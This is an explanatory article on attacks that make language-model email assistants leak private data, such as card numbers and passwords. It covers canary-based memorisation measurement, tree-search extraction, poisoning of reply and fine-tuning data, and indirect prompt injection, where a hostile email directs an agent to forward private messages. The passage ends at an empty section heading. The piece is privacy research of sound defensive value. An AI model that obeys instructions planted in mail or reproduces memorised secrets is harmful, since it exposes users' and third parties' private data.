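# Adversarial Attacks That Make Language Models Reveal Private Data, with Email Assistants as the Main Case

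## What private data can an email assistant leak, and how?

An email assistant is any feature that uses a language model to complete, suggest, write or send email. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by choosing from them. Mailboxes hold passwords, card numbers, medical news and business plans. If the developer trained the model on people's mail, or if the assistant reads mail while it works, an outsider can sometimes obtain this data by giving the model carefully chosen text. Researchers call deliberate manipulation of a model's input or training data an adversarial attack.

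Suppose Alice emails Bob her card number so he can book them a hotel. Her message contains the words "my card number is", followed by sixteen digits. Whether a stranger can get those digits depends first on the kind of email assistant involved.

### Three kinds of email assistant

Gmail Smart Compose finishes sentences while the user types. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that runs on almost every keystroke and must return nine out of ten suggestions within 60 milliseconds. Its input is the draft so far, the subject line, the email being answered, the date and the user's locale. Google's engineers used about 8 billion English messages written by Gmail users, 80% for training and the rest for testing. Before training, their software replaced rare words, personal names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Each user also has a small personal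 model trained on a few months of their own sent mail, and the system blends its probabilities with those of the shared model. A phrase that only Alice's personal model has learned can appear only in her drafts, whereas the shared model serves all users.

Smart Reply offers short, complete answers to an incoming message. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original design, in which the model calculates how probable each reply is but can pick only from a list that the engineers compiled in advance from the most frequent anonymised sentences in users' mail. A number that Alice sent once cannot get onto that list. The system in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) also searched a fixed set and typically showed three suggestions.

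Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Combing for Credentials*, consider this ranking approach safer but less useful than a generative one, in which the model composes the reply itself. Google has since moved towards composition. In January 2026, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, an update to Smart Reply that drafts an answer from the conversation in the user's own style. (Gemini is Google's family of language models.) A freely composed reply can contain any string of characters, including digits from an earlier message. The length of the suggestion also affects the user's role. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on mobile email, cites a finding that whole-message suggestions turn people into editors, while sentence suggestions leave them a greater sense of agency. The paper proposes a design between the two.

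An agent searches the mailbox, reads what it finds and acts on it. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes one that can summarise email threads, write drafts, forward messages and reply. Google designed Spark to ask the user before it sends anything. OpenAI's ChatGPT can connect to Gmail and Outlook, and its listed permissions for Outlook include reading and sending mail. Users choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval. The most permissive setting lets supported actions run without further confirmation. OpenAI offers this setting only for some apps or accounts and says it carries elevated risk. In October, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* that Google was developing agent tasks inside Gmail itself, also with human confirmation before any email is sent.

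### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the example of "Mary had a little": a model of English should assign a high probability to "lamb" and a low one to "the", although "the" is a far more common word. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. As Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

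Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Alice's card shows why the product matters. After the words "my card number is", a model with no information about her card might give each digit a probability of about one in ten, so the chance of its writing all sixteen correctly is one in ten thousand million million. If training had raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the chance would be 0.9 to the sixteenth power, or nearly one in five.

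The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The models that Google's engineers compared for Smart Compose had between 78 million and 507 million weights, while a large recent model can have hundreds of billions. Training software sets the weights by taking a batch of text, computing the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and shifting the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection, often several times. If Alice's email is in the collection, the procedure that teaches the model to follow "kind" with "regards" also makes her digits a little more probable after "my card number is". Carlini and colleagues call it unintended memorisation when a model retains rare text like this that doesn't help it with its task.

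Most developers now fine-tune an existing model for each product rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. For suggested replies, this set consists of messages paired with the answers people gave. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses also teaches a model to follow requests in plain language, which every modern assistant relies on.

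A model's weights don't change while it answers, so information specific to a request has to come from the context, which is all the text the model is given for one answer. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved emails. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. Labels and separators can mark where an email begins, but they are also tokens, and the model's response to them is learned in training. Nothing in the basic design stops a sentence in an email from influencing the output as a sentence from the user would.

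A language model produces only text, so an agent also needs software that carries out actions. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains how the two work together. The application's developer describes the available operations to the model, such as searching mail or sending a message. The model writes a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. When Bob asks his assistant to finish the hotel booking, the model might request a search for Alice's recent messages. The software runs the search and adds the results, including the card number, to the model's context.

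### Two places where Alice's number can end up

The number can enter the model's weights only if someone trains the model on the email. Smart Compose shows that providers have trained on email at great scale, although Chen and colleagues also report extensive tests to ensure that the model had memorised only phrases common to several users. Policies are now more restrictive. Google states in *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that it does not train its foundational models, including Gemini, on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail keeps no data after completing a request.

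Some exceptions connect the two routes. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* warns holders of personal accounts that data they choose to share with the separate Gemini Apps may be used for training. OpenAI may also train on information from connected apps if a user on a consumer plan has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, but by default it does not do so for business customers. Bob's assistant could therefore read Alice's email for an ordinary task today, and the text could become training data for a later model. Only Bob controls the setting that governs this, even though the card is Alice's.

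Data can leak through an assistant's context even if the model was never trained on it. An assistant with permission to search Bob's mailbox can load an exact copy of the number whenever a task calls for it. If the provider promises to discard the data afterwards, that limits how long the provider holds it, but the email stays in the mailbox and the next search can load it again.

These differences determine who can attack. Once the number is in the weights of a shared model, any user of that model is a possible attacker, even one who has never heard of Alice or Bob. The attacker must find a prompt that makes the model output the digits, and has little control over whose secret appears. When the number is in the assistant's context instead, the attacker needs a way to reach the particular assistant handling that mailbox, but a successful attack yields an exact copy of the number with Alice's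 name attached.

The defences differ for the same reason. A developer can protect the weights by removing sensitive text before training or by limiting how much any one message can change the model during training, but neither measure protects an email that the assistant opens afterwards. Bob can protect his context by narrowing what the assistant may read and where it may send things, or by deleting Alice's message, though deleting it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

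### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to get the model to reveal private data, produce harmful output such as a convincing fraudulent email, or take an action such as deleting a message. These aims can overlap when the target is an agent, because sending an email is an action and the email can contain Alice's card number. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

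Having a model's weights gives the fullest access. Anyone with a copy can run the model without limit, read every probability it produces and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. When developers publish the weights, anyone can get a copy.

Carlini and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can query the model as often as they like and see the probabilities of its outputs, but cannot see its internals. This attacker is still powerful, because they can submit candidate card numbers and look for one to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, even if no user would ever see that number as a suggestion.

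Jayaraman and colleagues study suggested replies, assuming an outside attacker who, like most users, sees only text. The attacker can submit a message and read the proposed replies, but the provider's software cleans up the message before it reaches the model. The software removes any end-of-message marker and adds its own at the very end. An attacker with direct access to the model could put words after the marker, where they served as the start of the reply. With 20 queries, this attack recovered about 15 of the email addresses that the researchers had planted in the training data. When the marker was forced to the end, the corresponding attack recovered about one. The model was the same in both cases, so results from direct queries can greatly overstate what someone could extract through the product. The restriction does not guarantee protection, however, and the researchers went on to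 design attacks for the narrower interface.

The least access an attacker can have is the ability to send an email, which everybody has. If a provider fine-tunes on users' mail, an attacker can poison the training data by opening two accounts and sending chosen text from one to the other. If Bob uses an email agent, an email to him gives the attacker's text to a model that can search his mailbox and may be able to send messages. The attacker can't see the model's output but can still get the data if a tool call delivers it.

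### Extraction, jailbreak and indirect prompt injection

People often use these terms loosely for any attempt to trick a language model. The clearest way to distinguish them is by who writes the hostile text and whom it harms.

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Email example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attack | Someone querying a model trained on private mail | A stranger types "my card number is" and the assistant completes it with Alice's digits | Alice, whose message was in the training data |
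| Jailbreak | The assistant's own user | A user disguises a request for a fake bank notice, which the model would normally refuse to write | The people who receive the notice |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party whose material the model reads | An email to Bob contains hidden instructions to forward Alice's message to an outside address | Bob and Alice |

The categories can overlap. An injected email may borrow phrasing from jailbreaks to get past a model's training, and an extraction attack may begin with poisoning. But a defence against one can miss another entirely. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which helps when a user asks for a fake bank notice. That training can miss an injected email that says "Forward this message to my accountant", because the request is legitimate when Bob makes it, and a check on the wording alone cannot tell the two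 cases apart. It can also miss an extraction attack in which a stranger types "my card number is" for the model to complete, because those words ask for nothing improper.

In one example of prompt injection from Google's guidance on Spark, an instruction makes the agent send a user's Gmail messages to an external service without the user's knowledge. Google warns users that confirmation prompts and other safeguards do not guarantee protection, and calls their active supervision the most important safeguard. Supervision is harder when the assistant starts working without a new request from the user. If a user has set ChatGPT to run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, an attacker's email can start that task. The approval settings determine whether a person then reviews the outgoing message.

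## Does a model trained on email memorise the card numbers in it?

A model can memorise card numbers from email, but whether it does depends heavily on how much other text it learns from and how often the number appears in training. *The Secret Sharer*, the founding study of the subject, showed how to measure this sort of memorisation and how to extract what a model has memorised. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on individual employees' mail and recovered three of ten real secrets, including two card numbers. They also tested Smart Compose, which was trained on billions of messages, and could not extract even a phrase they had planted 10,000 times.

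### How to measure memorisation

Carlini and colleagues measured unintended memorisation by planting canaries in training data. Canaries are random sequences used to test whether a model memorises them. The rules of English can't predict a random nine-digit number, so if a trained model gives the planted number a far higher probability than other nine-digit numbers, it has probably memorised it from the training data.

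Their first trial used 5 megabytes of financial news and a model that had about 600,000 weights and wrote one character at a time. They added one sentence containing a nine-digit US social security number to the news and trained the model in the ordinary way. When they then typed the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the model supplied the remaining digits.

For a finer measurement they planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and compared it with the same sentence ending in every other nine-digit number, a billion candidates in all. They scored each candidate by its log-perplexity, which adds up, token by token, how improbable the model makes the text:

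log-perplexity = −log₂ Pr(x₁) − log₂ Pr(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Scores are in bits, and a score one bit lower means the text is twice as probable. The canary scored 14.63. The next candidate, 281265117, differs from it in one digit and scored 18.56, so the canary is about 15 times as probable.

A log-perplexity means little by itself, because "Mary had a little lamb" would score well in any decent model of English, whether or not the rhyme was in its training data. What matters is how the canary compares with similar sequences that the model never saw. Its rank is its place in the list when all the candidates stand in order from the lowest log-perplexity to the highest. Here the rank is 1. Exposure turns the rank into bits:

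exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

For the canary, this gives log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) = 29.9 − 0, or about 30 bits. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20 bits. A candidate in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit, and the last has 0.

The formula compares how many guesses it takes to find the right number with and without the model. Without it, someone trying a billion numbers in random order needs about half a billion guesses. With the model, they can start from the most probable number and work down, so the number of guesses equals the right number's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the first count divided by the second, plus one bit that Carlini and colleagues added to simplify the formula. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

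The highest possible exposure rises with the number of candidates, from about 30 bits for nine digits to about 53 for sixteen. A social security number with a score of 30 is therefore ranked first, while a card number with the same score has millions of candidates ranked above it. Even a rank of 1 does not mean that the model will write the number unprompted. After "The random number is", the most probable first digit was 0, but the canary begins with 2, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would have missed it.

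The measure has outlasted the models it was built for. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

### Finding a secret without trying every number

Unlike a researcher who has planted a canary, an attacker doesn't know the number in advance. An attacker could score every candidate and take the best, but Carlini and colleagues calculated that scoring all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit numbers would take 4,100 years on an ordinary graphics processor. They avoided most of this work by adapting Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

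The method treats the possible numbers as a tree. The first digits branch from the root, the second digits branch from those, and each complete number is a leaf. Each branch has a length, −log₂ of the probability the model gives that digit, so the total length of the path to a leaf is that number's log-perplexity. Finding the most probable number therefore means finding the shortest path to a leaf.

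Suppose a secret has two digits, each of which can be 0, 2 or 7. The model's probabilities for the first digit are 0.5 for 0, 0.4 for 2 and 0.1 for 7. If the first digit is 0, the probabilities for the second are 0.4 for 2 and 0.3 each for 0 and 7. If the first digit is 2, they are 0.9 for 7 and 0.05 each for 0 and 2. The search keeps a list of the partial numbers it has reached and always extends the most probable one.

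| Step | Cheapest entry on the list | What the search adds (cost in bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty string (0) | 0 (1.00), 2 (1.32), 7 (3.32) |
| 2 | 0 (1.00) | 02 (2.32), 00 (2.74), 07 (2.74) |
| 3 | 2 (1.32) | 27 (1.47), 20 (5.64), 22 (5.64) |
| 4 | 27 (1.47) | nothing, because the number is complete |

The answer is 27, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking the most likely digit at each step would have produced 02, with a probability of 0.2. The search never examined the numbers that begin with 7, because 7 alone was already less likely than 27 and adding a digit can't raise the probability. With sixteen-digit numbers, each first digit the search skips saves the attacker from checking 10¹⁵ numbers.

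How many queries the search saves depends on how well the model has memorised the number. If the model gave every digit the same probability, no branch would stand out and the search might have to visit nearly all of them. For a fully memorised nine-digit canary, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Carlini and colleagues cut the running time by a further factor of 50 to 500 by extending many entries at once, since a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of inputs in the time it takes to evaluate one.

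They then used the search to check whether exposure predicts extraction. They trained several models to the same accuracy but with different amounts of memorisation, and tried to extract a nine-digit canary from each. They always succeeded when the canary's exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

Those figures exceed the theoretical maximum of 30 because they are estimates. Computing an exact rank can mean scoring every candidate, which the search avoids. The researchers instead scored a random sample, fitted a smooth curve to the results, and used the curve's tail to estimate what share of all candidates would beat the canary. The estimated share can be below one in a billion even when there are only a billion candidates, which helps distinguish a canary that barely comes first from one that comes first by a wide margin.

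The attacker needs the model's probabilities and the words around the secret. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the search is poorly suited to real attacks, because most products return only the most likely output. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the attacker sees only the model's top predictions.

### Ten real secrets in the Enron emails

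A planted number might be unusually easy to memorise, so Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on secrets that people had sent in real emails. They used the Enron Email Dataset, which contains several hundred thousand messages between Enron employees that a US regulator released while investigating the company. Some of the messages include card numbers and social security numbers.

The researchers removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and company-wide emails. They then trained a separate model for each employee who had sent at least one secret, using 1.7 to 5.6 megabytes of that person's mail. They kept the version of each model that predicted unseen text best. They looked for ten secrets and extracted three.

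| Type of secret | Highest possible exposure | Estimated exposures | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number (four) | 53 bits | 52, 48, 36, 29 | The two at 52 and 48 |
| Social security number (six) | 30 bits | 32, 22, 16, 13, 13, 10 | The one at 32 |

The social security number's estimated exposure of 32 bits is above the maximum for nine digits, while the card number's 48 bits is below the maximum for sixteen, even though the search found it. Taken literally, 48 bits would rank the card number about 35th. Errors of this size are expected from a fitted curve. The estimate for a highly exposed secret depends on the extreme tail, where the researchers have no samples, and a slight misfit there can shift the result by several bits.

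The other seven secrets had also left clear traces in the model. An exposure of 36 bits cuts the candidates for a card number from 10¹⁶ to about 145,000. The lowest exposure of the ten was 10 bits, for a social security number, and even there a number the model had never seen would score as high by chance only about once in a thousand times.

The attack took at most a few hours, but the researchers ran it on their own machines, with many queries at once. A stranger querying a model over the internet would need longer. The researchers also trained each model on only one person's mail, so any one number was a much larger part of the training data than it would be in a shared model.

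Recent models can also learn personal data from these emails. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports on LLaDA-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that fills in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. After the model was fine-tuned on the Enron mail for five passes, between 18% and 35% of the personal data that the attacks produced was correct, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

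### Why Smart Compose gave a different result

The Smart Compose canaries were sequences of five or seven random words. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the first two and last two words, which left one or three to find. They planted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on about a billion sequences.

A canary that occurred once showed no sign of memorisation, and one that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. With the 50,000-word vocabulary that Chen and colleagues describe, the maximum exposure would be about 16 bits for one missing word and 47 for three. Carlini and colleagues judged that an exposure of 10 was far too low for their search to extract the canary, let alone for a user to find it by chance. They also used the results to limit how much rare text could influence the finished model.

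The most obvious difference from Enron is the amount of data, but the canary's share of the data can't be the whole explanation. The canary made up 10,000 of a billion sequences, or one in 100,000. In the earlier experiment, the sentence with the nine-digit number took up 30 of about 5 million characters, or roughly one part in 170,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts sequences and the other characters, but the canary was about as rare in the small model's training data, and that model memorised it completely.

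The number of passes through the data helps explain this. Training on the small models went through the same few megabytes many times, so even a sentence that appeared once in the data came up repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues say the readings in Smart Compose were low because, with so much data, each canary came up less often than it would in training that makes many passes.

Smart Compose's limited vocabulary gave card numbers some further protection. Its English model could write only the 50,000 most frequent words. If Alice typed her sixteen digits without spaces, they would count as one extremely rare word, and a placeholder would replace them before training. Current language models lack this protection because they can build any number from tokens of a few digits each.

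### Memorisation starts long before overtraining

Overtraining is one possible explanation for why a model memorises a card number. A model is overtrained when further training still improves its predictions on the training text but worsens its predictions on new text. If overtraining were the only cause of memorisation, developers could prevent it by stopping training before that point.

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea by training a model on 5% of the financial news, a sample small enough to cause overtraining quickly. The model's error on unseen text fell until the tenth pass and then rose. The canary's exposure climbed steeply over the same ten passes, then stopped rising, and was slightly lower by the fortieth pass. Stopping training at the tenth pass, when the model was most accurate on unseen text, would therefore have left memorisation at its peak.

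In a second run, on 10% of the text, the researchers measured exposure after every batch. It jumped each time the model trained on the batch containing the canary, then drifted, mostly downwards, until the next time. Exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three, enough to cut the expected number of guesses more than a hundredfold. The model was still learning English at this stage. Standard remedies for overtraining, also tested in the paper, did not prevent extraction.

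Later studies of larger models have similar findings. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of open research models, through training and finds that much of the memorisation happens early. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some memorisation is unavoidable at the point where a model predicts new text best. The amount it finds depends on the measure. In one of its test languages, a fixed recall threshold detected no memorisation, while measures that use a suitable comparison for each string counted nearly every string as memorised.

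### What model size and repetition change

Larger models memorise more. In *The Secret Sharer*, widening a small model from 50 to 250 units per layer raised the canary's exposure from 9.9 to 35.4 when the model trained on batches of 128 examples. With batches of 16, the widest model reached only 6.4, although models of the same size reached similar accuracy with either batch size. Memorisation therefore depends on both model size and training settings, such as batch size, that a developer might choose purely for speed.

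In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how size affects memorisation in modern models. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, making one pass through a million passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, wrote the next 50 exactly. A model ten times as large memorised about 2.5 times as many conversations with chatbots, 2.7 times as much program code and 6.8 times as much general web text. These multipliers are approximate because they come from five model sizes. Memorisation also depends on the model family. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds a lower rate in OLMo 3 than in its predecessor, OLMo 2, at the same sizes.

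Borkar and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia memorised 4.6% of the Enron email passages after a single pass, about 300 times its rate for general web text. But much of this was text that recurs across the mailbox, such as headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages. The high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised a card number that one employee sent once.

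Other studies also find that models rarely memorise text after a single encounter. Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, trained small predictive-text models for one pass and found no tendency to memorise test sentences that appeared eight times or fewer. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models while they train, notes that apparent cases of memorisation after one encounter are often reconstructions of standard templates. These findings don't contradict the case of the small model that memorised a canary from a single sentence, because that model was trained on the sentence again in every pass.

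The best evidence on repetition comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models specifically to study memorisation. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with passages inserted up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in the larger body of text, so it depends on how frequent a secret is relative to the rest of the training data. The 8-billion model also needed fewer copies to memorise a passage than the 1-billion model.

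Some of the inserted passages were invented biographies. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training text, an attacker who already knew most of it could extract personal details with nearly 100% accuracy from the larger model trained on the smaller body of text. Accuracy was considerably lower when the attacker knew only the name. A stranger who has never seen Alice's email would be closer to the attacker who knew only the name.

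How easily a passage can be extracted also depends on when the model sees it. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Passages inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread evenly. They suggest placing sensitive data early, but that advice may not hold for fine-tuning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model on banking queries with eight copies of each canary. When the size of each weight adjustment stayed constant, late canaries had much higher exposure than early ones. When the adjustments shrank towards the end of training, as they do in many real training runs, the result reversed, with a typical exposure of 8.8 for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones.

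The same study also fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, using four-digit codes as the secrets, which limited exposure to a maximum of 13.3. Codes that appeared twice showed no sign of memorisation when every canary appeared twice, but they did when the training data also contained other canaries with up to 64 copies. Wei and colleagues had found little such interference, but they compared quite different kinds of inserted text, such as biographies and exam questions. A developer who plants a few canaries can't assume that their exposure will match that of the real secrets in the data.

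The largest effect that Schwarzschild and colleagues found came from whether the rough email already contained the code, not from how often the code was repeated. If the model could carry the code over into the polished version, it learned to copy, and once the researchers hid the code, its exposure stayed at chance even after 64 appearances in training. If they blanked out the code in the rough email, so that the model had to produce it from the surrounding words alone, 16 appearances were often enough for the model to write out the exact code.

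The same distinction would apply to Alice's card. Suppose a provider fine-tunes an assistant on pairs of messages and replies. If Bob's reply quotes the card number from Alice's email, the pair mostly teaches the assistant to copy numbers from the message it is answering. If the model is instead trained to write Alice's own email, and nothing before it contains the number, the model can predict the digits better only by linking them to Alice's words. A test that plants canaries only in messages quoted by their replies could miss a card number that the model memorised from an email it was trained to write.

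## Can an outsider draw secrets out of suggested replies?

Researchers acting as outsiders have extracted passwords and full login details from suggested replies by sending 20 messages. Their model generated its own replies, and its training data contained each secret many times, along with five message-and-reply pairs that the researchers had planted. Someone who wanted Alice's card number would need similar conditions, starting with a provider that trains a reply model on mail like hers.

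### Picking a reply from a list or writing a new one

A ranking system, which picks from a fixed list of replies, can't display Alice's card number even if its model has memorised it, as long as the engineers keep private details off the list. A generative system writes its own replies, so it could display the number. The provider can filter these replies, but must then recognise which ones contain secrets.

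Leakage depends more on what text the system can display than on which type of model produces it. Jayaraman and colleagues classify Gmail's original Smart Reply as generative, but it could show only replies from a predefined list, so a stranger could extract no more from it than from a ranking system.

Both designs can learn from private mail. Microsoft's *How Azure Machine Learning service powers suggested replies in Outlook* describes sampling more than 100 million messages from a broad user base and turning them into pairs of messages and replies. Jayaraman and colleagues set out to attack generative models trained on pairs like these.

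### What the suggestion box keeps from an attacker

In earlier extraction attacks, the attacker supplies the words that come before a secret, reads the probabilities of the next token, adds a likely one and repeats. This fails against a reply model, which learns from examples made up of a message, an end-of-message marker and a reply, and so continues only text after the marker. The provider's software always puts the marker at the end of what the attacker sends, so the model never continues the attacker's words.

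If "my card number is" comes before the marker, the model replies to it, perhaps with "Thanks, got it," instead of completing it. The attacker also sees only three finished replies, without their probabilities, and so can't use the tree search from *The Secret Sharer*.

Asking for the secrets outright gave the attacker almost no advantage. Jayaraman and colleagues tried both a message that asked for email addresses and a remark about the weather in the test where the marker's position cut the number of extracted addresses from about 15 to about one. The two messages worked almost equally well in each position.

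### How planted text draws out other people's secrets

Jayaraman and colleagues got around the restriction by poisoning the training data. People tend to write secrets in predictable forms. Meeting invitations, for example, give an ID and a passcode in the same layout every time. An attacker who knows the form can plant a few message-reply pairs in which the message asks for such secrets and the reply lists made-up ones in that form.

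The model learns from these pairs to answer such a request with, say, a series of passwords. It has separately learned from other people's replies which strings tend to follow the word "password". When the attacker later sends the planted message, the model begins the kind of reply it learned from the attacker and often fills it with real passwords. Planting five pairs worked better than planting 50, probably because a model that sees the made-up passwords too often repeats those instead.

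The researchers tested this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 message-and-reply pairs from the discussion site Reddit, with 100 simulated secrets of each type inserted at random places in the replies. Each secret appeared ten times. Before training, they removed full email addresses, social security numbers and internet addresses, as a provider might. They chose simulated secrets that would survive this cleaning, so the "email addresses" were only the part before the @ sign.

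| Secrets recovered out of 100 | From suggestions, 1 query | From suggestions, 20 queries | With direct access, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 6 | 22 | 32 |
| Passwords | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| Address and password together | 2 | 17 | 31 |

The figures for direct access come from *Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues. In that version, the attacker compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the original GPT-2 and follows the tokens that have become most likely. One comparison in the later version lists 41 passwords and 27 credentials for this attack, so small differences between the columns mean little. The restricted attacker did about as well as the one with direct access on passwords, but clearly worse on credentials.

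The attacker can't tell from the suggestions alone which secrets are real. Twenty queries produce 60 suggestions, and if each contained five passwords, as the planted replies did, the attacker would have up to 300 candidates to check. The researchers took the planted passwords from a public list of the 10,000 most common. Picking 300 at random from that list would find only a handful of the 100 planted passwords, so recovering 37 is strong evidence of a leak. A password is far more useful with its matching email address, because the attacker then knows which account to try.

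Without the planted pairs, the restricted attack recovered no credentials. The researchers think this is because no ordinary message would prompt a reply that contains them.

How the product chooses its three suggestions also affects how much leaks. The figures above come from random sampling, which produces varied replies. When GPT-2 instead searched for the most probable replies, the three were nearly identical, and 20 queries recovered 15 passwords instead of 37. But a provider has good reason to want variety, since three nearly identical suggestions are of little use.

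The attack often recovered secrets with lower exposure scores than others it missed, so a low score did not mean a secret was safe. On the same system, stopping training early reduced the leak, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one training record can change the model, almost eliminated it.

### Poisoning newer and larger models

Planted text can also make a model more likely to memorise secrets it is trained on later. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes a language model on its employees' emails and chats. The attacker plants harmless-looking sentences that end in a type of personal data, such as a card number, followed by random digits. Training on these sentences makes the model more likely to memorise real numbers verbatim when it later trains on them. The attacker then types text resembling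 what came before the real number and lets the model continue.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on the Enron emails. The secret they tried to extract was a 12-digit number, like a card number without its first four digits. They repeated the whole procedure at least 100 times for each setting and counted a success only if the model wrote all 12 digits. They succeeded in 10% of runs with 50 planted sentences that had nothing in common with the text around the secret, and in none without planted sentences.

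The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker had a rough idea of the text surrounding the secret. When the secret followed a short biography of a user, planting biographies of the American statesman Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to about 40%. The paper's main reported range is 10% to 50%, and the most favourable settings reached 80%. In many failed runs, the model still wrote the first six to nine digits correctly. Card numbers also contain a check digit, which lets an attacker discard most wrong guesses without attempting a purchase.

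The attacker did not need the victim's exact words either. Changing details such as the name, job and city in the final prompt increased the success rate. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that the model had associated the number with a range of similar texts. A stranger who can guess that Alice wrote about a hotel booking might therefore succeed without knowing her exact sentence.

These rates don't apply directly to suggested replies. Panda's attacker can type any prompt and have the model continue it, but in suggested replies the end-of-message marker prevents this. The researchers also usually queried the model right after it had trained on the secret, whereas a real attacker has to wait for the provider to finish training the model and release it. In one test, the success rate fell to zero after 1,000 further training steps on other text. In another, with ten secrets and 100 planted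 sentences for each, the chance of recovering at least one secret was still above 20% after 4,000 steps.

The planted sentences had to appear in training before the secret, but not immediately before. When 10,000 steps of ordinary training separated the two, the attack still succeeded in nearly 10% of runs on a fully pretrained model. An attacker could therefore plant text on the public web, wait for a developer to train a general model on it, and try to extract secrets after a company fine-tunes that model on private mail.

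*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) extends poisoning to whole passages, using models that developers fine-tune on conversations contributed by users. The attacker submits ordinary questions with answers, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a topic and receives one of those same questions as the reply. After training, the attacker asks the model for questions on about 400 topics, and some of those it returns are questions that other users contributed.

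The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On a set of 5,040 mathematics examples, 50 planted examples raised the share of other users' questions that Qwen2.5-14B reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. The effect varied widely. On the same data, 100 planted examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's share only from 2.31% to 2.77%.

| Study | Target | Text planted | What the attacker can do | Success without and with planting |
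|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Address and password together | 5 pairs among 100,000 | Send messages, read three suggestions | 0 and 17 of 100 secrets |
| Panda and colleagues | A 12-digit number | 50 sentences, one per training batch | Type any prompt, read the continuation | 0% and 10% of training runs |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Mathematics questions | 50 examples added to 5,040 | Type any prompt, read the answer | 2.38% and 8.84% of questions |

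Furukawa and Oprea did not target personal data, and their measure would overstate how much of it leaked, because they accept small differences in wording and a card number with one wrong digit is useless. Their attack also takes about 40,000 responses, compared with 60 suggestions in the Smart Reply study. But their work adds evidence that a few contributed examples can still increase leakage from models far larger than GPT-2, even when the attacker knows only the general subject of the other users' text.

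### How often must a secret repeat?

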